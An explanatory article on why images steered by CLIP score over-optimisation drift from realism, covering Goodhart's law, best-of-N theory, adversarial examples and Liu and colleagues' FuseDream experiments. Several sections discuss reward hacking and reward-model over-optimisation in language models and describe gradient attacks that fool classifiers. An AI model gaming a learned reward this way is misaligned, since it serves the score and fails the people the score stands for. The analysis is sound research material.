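# Over-optimising CLIP in a generator's latent space: why high-scoring images stop looking real

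## How CLIP is used to steer an image generator

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, released by OpenAI in January 2021, that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. To steer an image generator, a program starts it on a random input, scores the resulting image against a text such as "a sunset", and repeatedly adjusts the input to raise the score. Artists and programmers made millions of pictures this way in 2021 and 2022, and they found that the score tends to keep rising after the picture has stopped improving. Sometimes the picture hardly changes, and sometimes it fills up with smears and repeated texture. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It also happens when engineers tune language models against a learned measure of what people like, which is why it comes up in arguments about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what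 people want.

### The CLIP score

CLIP has two networks: an image encoder, which turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a text into a vector of the same length. In ViT-B/32, a small and widely used version, that length is 512 numbers. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks together on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that an image's vector points in a similar direction to the vector of its own caption but not to those of other images' captions.

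The usual measure of "similar directions" is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. With u for the image's vector and v for the text's, the CLIP score is

s(image, text) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom divides out their lengths, so only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

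A good match scores about 0.3, not close to 1 as a newcomer would expect. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports no negative values and a general range from roughly zero to 0.4. *Modest-Align* (2025) gives scores for some 567,000 pairs from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. The mean was 0.305, and only about one pair in 400 reached 0.4. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) compares ten famous paintings with their ten titles. Each painting scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with its own title and 0.20 or less with any other. An image of random noise scored between 0.12 and 0.18 with the same titles. The Mona Lisa therefore scores less than 0.2 above noise, so a gain of 0.1 is large.

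Ordinary photographs get low CLIP scores even with accurate captions because of the modality gap. *Cross the Gap* (2025) explains that CLIP's training leaves image vectors and text vectors in separate regions of the shared space, so even a perfect caption is some distance from its picture. This leaves a wide range of scores above 0.3 that ordinary photographs do not reach.

CLIP scores from different papers are not always directly comparable. Hessel and colleagues multiply the cosine by 2.5 to stretch it over the range from 0 to 1, and others do the same. As *Faster Diffusion* (2023) points out, some papers therefore report values around 0.75 where others report 0.3 for the same thing. The scale also differs between versions of CLIP. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that the DataComp project kept the best-matching 30% of its web data by using a cut-off of 0.281 with ViT-B/32, but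 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14.

People had good reason to trust the CLIP score. *LAION-400M* (2021), a public dataset of images and captions, excludes every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold its makers picked by looking at examples. Hessel and colleagues compared the score with 17,000 expert ratings of photo captions and found a rank correlation of 0.51, slightly better than the best of the older measures, which need human-written captions to compare against. But these were ordinary photographs, whereas an optimiser changes an image specifically to raise its score.

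### Generators, latent codes and the prior

A generator is a function g that turns a list of numbers z, called the latent code, into an image x = g(z). Normally, the program draws z at random from a fixed distribution called the prior, which is usually a Gaussian where the numbers are independent, each with mean zero and variance one.

What the code consists of depends on the kind of generator:

- A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. Its code is noise with no meaning before training. BigGAN, a GAN that many people paired with CLIP, also takes a second vector for the kind of object, out of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet photo collection.
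- An autoencoder learns to compress images and restore them, and its decoder is the half that restores. Here the code is a compressed picture, a grid in which each cell describes one patch. In VQGAN, an autoencoder with some GAN training added, each cell takes its value from a learned "codebook" of patch descriptions.
- A diffusion model begins with a field of noise, as large as the image or a compressed version of it, and removes the noise over many steps. Its code is the starting noise.

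The prior matters because it identifies the codes the generator was trained on, while the function g returns an image for any code. Freiberger and colleagues, for example, searched over codes for the decoder of Stable Diffusion, a popular image model. The code for an image 336 pixels square has 7,056 numbers, and they started the search from a standard Gaussian draw. The Euclidean length of such a draw is close to 84, the square root of 7,056, and almost always falls between 82 and 86. A draw almost never has a length of 60 or 120, but the decoder still turns codes of those lengths into images, and a search can easily reach them if nothing constrains the code.

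CLIP-guided VQGAN has even less to keep its images realistic. *CLIP-Guided Image Synthesis* (Schölzel, 2022) describes how VQGAN uses a separate network to learn which codebook entries go together across a whole picture. The CLIP-guided version skips that network and passes its codes directly to the decoder, which can still produce convincing patches, but nothing checks whether they form a coherent scene.

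### One round of latent optimisation

With the text t held fixed, the program looks for the code z that maximises s(g(z), t). Each round goes as follows.

1. The generator turns the current code into an image.
2. CLIP's image encoder turns the image into a vector, and the program takes the cosine with the text's vector. This is the score.
3. The program works out how the score would respond to a small change in each number of the code. It does so by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. Going back through the image encoder gives a direction of change for every pixel. Going on back through the generator converts those pixel changes into changes of the code.
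4. The program moves the code a small step in the direction that raises the score, and starts again. The weights of both networks stay frozen throughout.

The third step comes down to one line:

∇z s = Jᵀ ∇x s

Here ∇x s is the list of pixel changes that would raise the score fastest, and J is the table of how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any pixel change that no small adjustment of the code can produce, however much that change would raise CLIP's score.

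In *VQGAN-CLIP*, Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) ran 400 such rounds per picture, which took just under four minutes on a consumer graphics card. In *Generative Search Engines*, Colton, Smith and colleagues (2021) found that the search with BigGAN usually settled in fewer than 200 steps and sometimes in 50. The original program had no rule for when to stop, so the user watched the picture and ended the run when it looked good, or gave up on it.

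In practice, hardly anyone scored only the whole, unaltered image. Colton and colleagues tried this because it is simpler and faster, but report that it "doesn't work". The program they were using averaged the CLIP score over 128 random crops of the image. Crowson and colleagues also flipped, tilted and recoloured their crops and added noise to them, mainly to steady the gradient. Still, the need for these steps was an early sign that the raw CLIP score makes a poor target.

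### Why people expected the results to look real

Without a generator, an optimiser can set every pixel independently, and far more arrangements of pixels look like static than like a photograph. A generator seems to solve this because it has learned to make pictures that look like its training images, and the optimiser can only choose among the pictures the generator can make. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) stated this expectation in *FuseDream*, writing that the objective above "confines the output image within the space of natural images" while raising its match with the text, as scored by CLIP.

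The argument is sensible but has two weaknesses. First, the generator is trained to make realistic images only from codes that are likely under the prior, and nothing in the objective keeps the search among those codes. Liu and colleagues did take the common precaution of clipping BigGAN's noise to the range from −2 to 2. Second, and harder to fix, an image can look natural and still contain small changes in colour or texture that raise its score without making it match the text better. The generator doesn't filter out all of these changes, because a generator that can show a dog in different light can also adjust the light slightly.

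### Big Sleep and VQGAN+CLIP

The problem became familiar through two tools. According to ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, a history of the scene written at the time, CLIP was released on 5 January 2021 and people were steering generators with it a day later. Within a few weeks Ryan Murdock, an artist and programmer, published Big Sleep, which pairs CLIP with BigGAN. Around April, Murdock and Katherine Crowson began to use VQGAN instead of BigGAN. Anyone with a web browser could run these programs in a free online notebook. Crowson and colleagues count more than 10 million uses of VQGAN+CLIP on commercial sites alone by spring 2022.

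The method worked for getting a subject into a picture. Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate how well images fitted their prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN+CLIP averaged 4.6 over twelve prompts, against 3.3 for the best rival system they could obtain. However, the raters were told to put the match with the prompt ahead of image quality, so their scores are weak evidence about realism. For prompts that asked for a subject in a given artist's style, Colton and colleagues would have shown other people only about one image in five. Their rejects included blank or roughly patterned images, images too noisy to read, and images that gave the right general impression but were incoherent up close.

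Many users did not mind that the images looked unreal. ML Berkeley praises them as "weird, trippy, and abstract". The art of 2021 is therefore weak evidence about how often optimisation goes wrong, since people posted the pictures they liked, and those may include dreamlike images that fail as photographs.

### Two forms of drift

Drift is the growing gap between the CLIP score and what people see in the image as optimisation continues. It takes two very different-looking forms.

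Sometimes the image hardly changes while the score climbs. Liu and colleagues saw this with BigGAN, where a run that started from a dog and aimed for a cat reached a high score but still showed a dog. The image stays realistic, so a check on image quality would not reveal that it doesn't match the text.

In the other case, the image changes a great deal and gets worse. Crowson and colleagues found that VQGAN without constraints gave "unstructured" pictures. Averaging over altered crops made them more coherent but still left "patches of unwanted textures". Penalising the size of the numbers in the code helped further, which fits the idea that the search had moved outside the range of codes the decoder handles well. The subject may be easy to recognise, but the image no longer looks realistic.

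Keeping the latent code close to the prior should prevent the smears and textures, but it does not help a run that stayed close to its starting picture.

### Adversarial examples and over-optimisation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network's output badly wrong. The dog that scores as a cat is close to this, although Liu and colleagues were trying to make a cat and did not intend to fool anything. Freiberger and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from fooling examples, which look like static or a meaningless pattern to a person but get a high score from the network. Both are adversarial points, which are inputs that the scorer rates highly but a human judge would not.

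Over-optimisation happens over a whole run, and means raising a score past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving or falls. The term comes from work on language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, connect it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. They used one large model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to imitate its scores, and then optimised against the smaller models. The large model's scores rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define the term more strictly, as the regime in which a higher score means a lower true reward. The broader sense suits images better, because the stricter one would exclude the dog, which got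 no worse as a picture.

Research on image models calls this kind of over-optimisation "reward hacking", which *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines as rising scores on images that people judge to be worse. Engineers now often adjust the generator's weights instead of its latent code, and they use scorers trained on people's choices between images. Faults persist, including the over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting that *NormGuard* (2026) lists. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that widely used scorers all fail to penalise structural artifacts, whatever they are supposed to measure.

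## Theory: why a scorer that is right on average has errors an optimiser can find

CLIP's training makes its scores accurate on average over ordinary captioned images. An optimiser searches for the single image with the highest score, which may be nothing like those images. Most of the theory of over-optimisation follows from this mismatch.

### What CLIP's training constrains

OpenAI trained CLIP on batches of N = 32,768 images with their captions. For each batch, the training program computes the CLIP score of every image with every caption. That gives about a billion scores, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs. Write s(j,k) for the score of image j with caption k. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is then, as *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) sets it out,

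L = −(1/2N) Σⱼ log [ exp(s(j,j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(j,k)/τ) ] − (1/2N) Σₖ log [ exp(s(k,k)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(j,k)/τ) ]

The first half turns each image's scores with all the captions into probabilities, and it is small when the true caption gets nearly all of the probability. The second half does the same for each caption across all the images. The temperature τ controls how much a small lead in score counts. Training adjusts τ too, and it ended at 0.01, the lowest value Radford and colleagues allowed.

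The loss is an average over pairs. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) proves that with enough batches, this average is close to its expected value over the distribution the pairs come from. More data of the same kind therefore improves the estimate of that expected value, but doesn't guarantee anything about a particular image.

The loss also depends only on differences between scores within a batch. Adding 0.1 to every score would leave it unchanged, so it doesn't define a correct score for a good match, such as 0.3. Once the true caption is clearly ahead, training has almost nothing left to correct. If the true caption scores 0.15 more than each of its 32,767 rivals, dividing by τ turns that lead into 15. Since e¹⁵ is about 3.3 million, the true caption already has 99% of the probability.

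Images outside the training data don't enter the loss. CLIP was trained on about 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, while the number of possible images 224 pixels square, the size that ViT-B/32 takes, has more than 362,000 digits. CLIP scores new photographs sensibly because they resemble photographs it was trained on, but the loss puts no limit on its scores for images that resemble nothing in the data. The loss only weakly constrains scores for rare images within the data. If one image in a million is of some odd kind, a large mistake on that kind barely changes the average, and training will leave the mistake in place if it lowers the loss on other images even slightly.

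### Accurate everywhere versus accurate on average

Let q(x) be the true quality of an image x, meaning the score a careful human judge would give it on CLIP's scale. This is an idealisation, since CLIP's training used captions, not such judgements. Let x̂ be the image with the highest CLIP score and x* the image with the highest quality.

If the score is within e of the quality for every image, then

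q(x̂) ≥ s(x̂) − e ≥ s(x*) − e ≥ q(x*) − 2e

The outer steps use the accuracy of the score, and the middle step holds because x̂ has the highest score. So maximising the score loses at most 2e in quality.

If the score's error is at most e only on average, there is no such bound. A set of images with probability p can have an error of e/p without raising the average above e. Since p can be arbitrarily small, the only limit on that error is that a cosine cannot exceed 1.

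The same condition applies when engineers choose designs by maximising the output of a learned model of an experiment. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025) notes that maximising the output would be enough if the model were accurate over the entire input space.

The 2e bound is a worst case, and some errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that equals the quality plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is right, so the top-scoring option is still the best. An error of 0.3 on every image would therefore do no damage, whereas the same error on only a few images can ruin the result.

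### An error on one code in a million

Suppose a scorer gives the correct score to all of a generator's images except those from one latent code in a million. Each of those codes produces an image that looks like static and should score 0.15, but scores 0.45. The error of +0.3 adds only 0.3 × 0.000001 = 0.0000003 to the average error, which is too little for an ordinary test to detect. But a search for the highest score will return such a code if it evaluates one, because almost no real photograph scores as high as 0.45 with its own caption.

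| Random codes tried | Chance of meeting a bad one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

Keeping the highest-scoring of 100 codes will almost always give a good picture, but with ten million codes the result will almost always be static.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version of this for language models. They study best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and returns the one a scorer rates highest. They assume the usual measure of the scorer's error, which is squared error averaged over the model's normal answers. Under that assumption, best-of-N gets worse once N passes a certain threshold. In one experiment on grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose with N and then fell, while the score kept rising.

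They also show that cleverer selection can only help so much. For any selection method there is some case where it falls short of the best available strategy by at least

¼ √(C · ε²)

Here ε² is the average squared error. The coverage, C, is large when the best strategy relies on outputs that the model rarely produces. For a strategy that always returns a one-in-a-million output, C is a million. The static example has ε = 0.0003, so the guaranteed shortfall is ¼ × 1,000 × 0.0003 = 0.075, which is 250,000 times the average error.

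The bad outputs don't even have to be very rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with only three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Over random draws, the correlation between score and quality is 0.88, which most people would consider excellent for a scorer, but the worst output gets the highest score.

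### Why a gradient needs far fewer tries

Generating ten million images would take a long time. Real runs of latent optimisation use a few hundred rounds, but they can still reach very rare codes because the gradient gives a direction to move in, while a random draw gives only one more score.

Suppose the score rises steadily along one direction in the space of codes and doesn't depend on anything else. If the codes come from a Gaussian prior, a random code's position along that direction is a standard normal number. A position of 4.75 or more comes up about once in a million draws. Gradient ascent with steps of length 0.1 gets there from position 0 in 48 steps. Reaching 9.26 would take about 10²⁰ random draws, but only 45 more steps. The number of draws needed grows faster than exponentially with distance, while the number of steps grows in proportion to it.

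A gradient search finds the error only if the slope leads to it. If the bad code were an isolated spike in an otherwise flat score, a gradient would find it no sooner than random draws would. But networks that learn by gradient descent tend to have useful slopes. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk by a computer-security researcher, has the line "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Both follow the network's gradient, training with respect to the weights and an attack with respect to the input.

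Some engineers use an optimiser to find a scorer's errors in advance. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) runs gradient ascent from the training examples, collects the inputs that the learned model probably scores too high, and trains the model to score them lower. If this is done crudely, the model also scores ordinary inputs too low.

### When half of the gain is error

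Selection can favour errors even when they are common. Suppose an image's score is the sum of its quality and an error, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. A program samples 10,000 images and keeps the one with the highest score.

The largest of 10,000 standard normal numbers is 3.85 on average. (*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of √(2 log N) for this average, which is 4.29 here.) The score has a variance of 2, so the winner's score averages √2 × 3.85 = 5.45. Quality and error each contribute 2.72 of this on average. Selecting with a perfect scorer would give an image with an average quality of 3.85.

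Gao and colleagues give the general formula. The share of the gain that is real is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The formula suggests why the dog stayed a dog when Liu and colleagues tried to turn it into a cat. Among images close to a given picture of a dog, the true match with "cat" hardly varies but CLIP's error may vary a good deal, in which case nearly all of the available gain in score is error. The gain from a single gradient step splits between quality and error in a similar way, with the squares of their slopes in place of their variances, as long as quality and error rise in unrelated directions.

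But this kind of error can't explain why images get worse, because it only makes quality rise more slowly than the score. In the normal example, going from 10,000 draws to a million still raises the quality of the highest-scoring draw from 2.72 to 3.44.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) name these effects in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The normal example shows *regressional Goodhart*, in which selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. *Extremal Goodhart* happens when the proxy takes extreme values in circumstances very different from those in which people observed it to work.

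Their extremal category has two forms. In the first, the learned relationship is a simplification that fits only the observed range. A low-degree polynomial, for example, can fit well where the missing terms are small and fail badly where they are large. In the second, the relationship itself changes beyond some point, as when the wind becomes too strong for an instrument to measure. CLIP's scores for images unlike any photograph are closest to the first form.

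They list two more kinds. *Causal Goodhart* comes from changing something that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. If photographs of dogs tend to have a certain texture, adding that texture to a picture raises its score without adding a dog. *Adversarial Goodhart* requires another agent with its own goals. A latent optimiser has no goals of its own, so adversarial points are not examples of adversarial Goodhart, despite the name.

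The regressional kind is easier to deal with. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone, and notes that ordinary Bayesian statistics can correct for the error. It compares the extremal kind to extrapolation, which is harder to anticipate because behaviour may change sharply outside the familiar range. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether the regressional kind should count as Goodhart's law at all, since an imperfect measure obviously leaves some error and the law is supposed to be about unexpected failures. That complaint is reasonable for images, because the smears and repeated textures are unexpected failures.

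Gao and colleagues found signs of both kinds in language models. With best-of-n sampling, they could describe the true reward by

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. They chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula puts the peak of the true reward at d = α/2β. Regressional error with a normal distribution cannot produce the fall after it, so they attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. This is an inference from the shape of the curve, as they did not measure the two effects separately. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), gives the same explanation: strong optimisation moves the outputs into regions that were thinly represented in the scorer's training data, and there superficial signs of quality dominate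 the score.

Heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, can also make the goal's value fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normal. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with a *lower* value of the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that with some heavy-tailed errors, optimisation ends up no better than not optimising, because the highest scores come almost entirely from error.

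These theorems concern scores that can grow without limit. A CLIP score cannot exceed 1, so they apply to CLIP only by analogy. We can still ask whether a very high score comes more often from a very good image or from a very large error. Real photographs rarely score above 0.4, so a score of 0.5 is already a sign of error.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes work by Khalaf and others showing that, depending on the scorer's errors, the true reward may rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

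### The generator is also right only on average

The generator's training has the same weakness as CLIP's. A GAN's loss is an average over codes drawn from the prior, so a kind of code the prior almost never produces has almost no influence on what the generator learns.

With a Gaussian prior, nearly all codes lie in a thin shell around the origin. The squared length of a code with d numbers is the sum of d squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The length itself is therefore close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 whatever d is. The typical length is 11.3 for d = 128, which was a common size for GANs, and 84 for the 7,056 numbers that Freiberger and colleagues searched over.

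Penalising long codes discourages an optimiser from moving outwards from the shell, but a strong penalty pulls codes towards the origin, where the generator was trained on almost no codes either. At d = 128, only about one draw in two million is shorter than 8. The Gaussian density is highest at the origin, but there is so little volume nearby that draws almost never land there.

Holding the length at √d is better, but it doesn't make a code typical. Random draws would produce the code that has moved 9.26 along a single direction about once in 10²⁰ tries. Its length is about 14.6 at d = 128, well outside the shell, but about 84.5 at d = 7,056, which is normal. An optimiser in a large latent space can therefore find extremely rare codes without leaving the shell.

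### The geometric account of adversarial examples

So far we have assumed that the errors exist. Researchers studying adversarial examples have tried to explain where they come from, though they usually study tiny changes that flip a classifier's answer, and a latent optimiser need not keep its changes small. In a LessWrong post, *The Goodhart Game*, John_Maxwell (2019) argues that the analogy with Goodhart's law is loose and amounts to little more than the fact that models make mistakes on some inputs. If one classifier is 99% accurate and another, with unrelated mistakes, is 99.9% accurate, someone who searches for inputs where they disagree will find the first one wrong about ten times out of eleven.

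That is a fair reason not to carry over every result, but in both cases it matters where a network's errors lie and whether an optimiser can reach them by following a gradient.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a network has to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then ran a gradient search confined to the sphere it started on. From random starting points on the inner sphere, it found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

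A simpler network, whose boundary between the spheres is an ellipsoid with 500 axes, shows how this can happen. It classifies every point correctly only if every axis has a length between 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, at least 325 axes were outside this range, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million test points. For a typical point, the errors from axes that are too long and axes that are too short cancel out. A gradient search can move the point along the bad axes until the errors no longer cancel out.

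In the most telling experiment, this network started from a perfect solution. Further training lowered the average loss, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and within 1,000 steps the search could find errors again.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that if a classifier gets any small fixed fraction of a sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of dimensions n grows, however the errors are arranged. The result applies almost directly to latent codes, because Gaussian codes lie close to a sphere of radius √n. By the corresponding theorem for Gaussians, if one code in a million is bad, at least half of all codes lie within 4.75 of a bad one. That distance is small compared with the distance between two random codes of 7,056 numbers, which is about 119.

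If this account is right, there should be bad codes near almost every starting point, even within the shell. Improving the scorer should increase the distance to them only slowly. Doubling it from 4.75 to 9.5 would require cutting the share of bad codes from one in a million to one in 10²¹. But the theorem gives only the distance to the errors. It doesn't show that following the slope of the score leads to them, and it gives no reason to expect two scorers to share them.

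*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) later proved similar theorems for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. But *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) showed that another method solves the two-spheres task almost perfectly, even under attack and with a modest amount of data. So the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found come from how the networks learned, not from the task itself.

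The distance to the nearest error could also be increased much more on real images than on the spheres. In a test on handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the images but was on average 6.59 away from an image. An ordinary network that was wrong on 0.7% of the images had errors only 1.3 away. Geometry alone doesn't explain why the network's errors are so close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, similarly treats the theorems as a warning about high dimensions that is probably not a full explanation.

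Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasise instead that natural images fill only a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of all pixel arrangements. Many directions lead away from that part, and a classifier may be wrong just outside it. If most adversarial points lie there, a generator should help a lot. A colour image 336 pixels square has 338,688 pixel values, 48 times as many numbers as the code that Freiberger and colleagues used. But a generator can't remove errors that lie among the normal data, like the ones on the spheres.

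### Predictive features that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a different explanation. Images contain faint patterns that predict what is in them, and networks learn these patterns because they help with classification. People don't notice the patterns, so when someone changes them, the network's answer looks absurd.

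They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With labels y equal to +1 or −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that f tends to agree with the label. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but not under such changes. Standard training does not distinguish between the two, since both reduce the average loss.

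Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard classifier put it in a different category, then labelled it with that category. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
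|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, new category chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered images, new category fixed by the old one | 43.7% |

Random guessing would get 10%. The last row is more surprising because everything a person can see in those training images consistently points to a wrong answer. The classifier must have learned something from the faint alterations that also holds for real photographs.

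CLIP's loss doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features either. If a faint pattern often accompanies cats in web photographs, using it helps CLIP pick the right caption. An optimiser can then add the pattern to a picture of a dog. On this account, more data of the same kind won't help, because the pattern really is predictive, and the same pattern should also fool a second scorer trained on similar data. Ilyas and colleagues report evidence for this with classifiers. The original adversarial examples most often fooled the network designs that had learned most from the altered images. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay that compares the two accounts, makes the same point with software. Two hastily written programs would probably not have the same bug, so random sloppiness is a poor explanation if different networks make the same mistakes.

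These features are less clearly useful outside ordinary classification. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that they are as useful as natural features, arguing that if they were, networks should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. This matters for CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions rather than from a fixed list of categories. The CIFAR-10 result makes it plausible that CLIP relies on these features, but doesn't establish it.

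The errors might arise from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap slightly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains how an attacker can exploit this overlap. Suppose 100 other concepts each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. If a change to the image activates each of them at a strength of 0.1, the total along the "cat" direction is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a real cat might produce. Ordinary images activate few concepts at once, so the overlaps rarely add up, but an optimiser can search for combinations of concepts whose overlaps do.

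*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, is enough to make small artificial networks vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, so this account also predicts that they share errors, even where the faint patterns have no predictive value. CLIP ViT-B/32 has to represent far more than 512 concepts in a shared space of 512 dimensions, so the mechanism could well apply, although the experiments did not test it on CLIP.

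Adversarial points can have different causes. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples do not use predictive features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of trained weights. A held-out scorer used to check a result is therefore likely to give a low score to an image that exploits a bug in the original scorer, but it may well also give a high score to an image full of predictive patterns that no person can see.

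## Experiments: gradient ascent in a GAN's latent space

If the theory is right, a scorer has errors close to almost any starting picture, and a gradient search will often find them. In 2021, Liu and colleagues showed this happening with CLIP in two small experiments and introduced FuseDream, a method meant to prevent it.

### A photograph that scores higher and looks the same

One demonstration needs no generator at all. Liu and colleagues took an ordinary photograph and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the score:

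x′ = x + ε · sign(∇x s)

The new image looked almost identical to the old one but had a much higher CLIP score.

Such a small change can raise the score so much because an image has so many pixel values. An image 224 pixels square has 150,528. Suppose each value moves in the direction that raises the score by ε = 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The score then rises by about 150,528/255, or 590, times the average slope. A gain of 0.1, which is large for CLIP, needs an average slope of only 0.00017, at which changing a single pixel value from dark to bright would hardly affect the score.

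Researchers had found this weakness in image classifiers years earlier, so it would have been surprising if CLIP didn't have it too. It was less obvious whether a generator would help.

### The dog that stayed a dog

In the other demonstration, Liu and colleagues started from a BigGAN code that produces a dog and optimised it for the text "A photo of a cat". The optimisation raised the CLIP score, but the image changed only slightly in colour and still showed a dog.

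They then repeated the run with AugCLIP, which averages the CLIP score over randomly altered copies of the image. This time the dog quickly turned into a white cat.

The AugCLIP run shows that BigGAN could get from this dog to a cat, which rules out a limit of the generator as the explanation for the plain run's failure. It also raised the plain CLIP score by about as much as the plain run did. So a cat with a similar score existed, and the plain search missed it because an image much closer to the dog scored just as well. Liu and colleagues describe two problems that make each other worse. High-scoring adversarial images lie close to any starting image, and a gradient search tends to get stuck at the first local maximum it reaches.

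This result comes from one dog, one text and one generator, so it shows that latent optimisation can fail in this way, but not how often it does. The paper also gives single pictures for three other dog prompts, including a flaming dog and a blue dog. Plain CLIP optimisation did badly on these too, and its results looked worse than Big Sleep's.

### Why this is an attack through the generator

The two demonstrations solve nearly the same problem. The attack on the photograph uses a small pixel change δ, chosen to maximise s(x + δ, t). The dog run uses a change δ to the starting code z₀, chosen to maximise s(g(z₀ + δ), t). In the dog run, δ affects the image only through the generator and its size is not constrained, but it stayed small because a small change was enough to raise the score.

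Security researchers had already used generators in this way on purpose. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, drop the usual requirement that an adversarial example be a slightly altered copy of a real image. They count any realistic image that a classifier labels differently from a human. To find such images they trained a GAN that draws a requested class, such as the digit 3, and searched its latent codes for a 3 that a classifier would read as something else. The quantity they minimised had three parts:

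- a term that falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label
- a penalty for moving the code far from its random starting point, so that different starts give different images
- a penalty if a second classifier no longer recognises a 3

Five people then labelled each image, and the attack counted as a success if the majority still saw the intended digit. One of the classifiers had a mathematical guarantee that changing each pixel by up to a tenth of its range could fool it on at most 5.8% of digits. Images from the latent search fooled it 88.8% of the time. This didn't violate the guarantee, which covered only small pixel changes to existing images, because the search generated new ones.

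Song and colleagues included the second classifier to help keep their digits recognisable while the label changed. Liu and colleagues had no such safeguard because they wanted the dog to change, but it kept its identity anyway. CLIP gives a score rather than a label, so the 2018 definition doesn't fit exactly, but the dog still counts as an adversarial point.

A generator of realistic images can express such subtle changes. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) reports the same for photographs of faces and scenes, where changes to the latent code too small to matter to a viewer altered a classifier's prediction.

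### AugCLIP

The AugCLIP score is the expected CLIP score of a randomly altered copy of the image:

s_aug(x, t) = E[ s(a(x), t) ]

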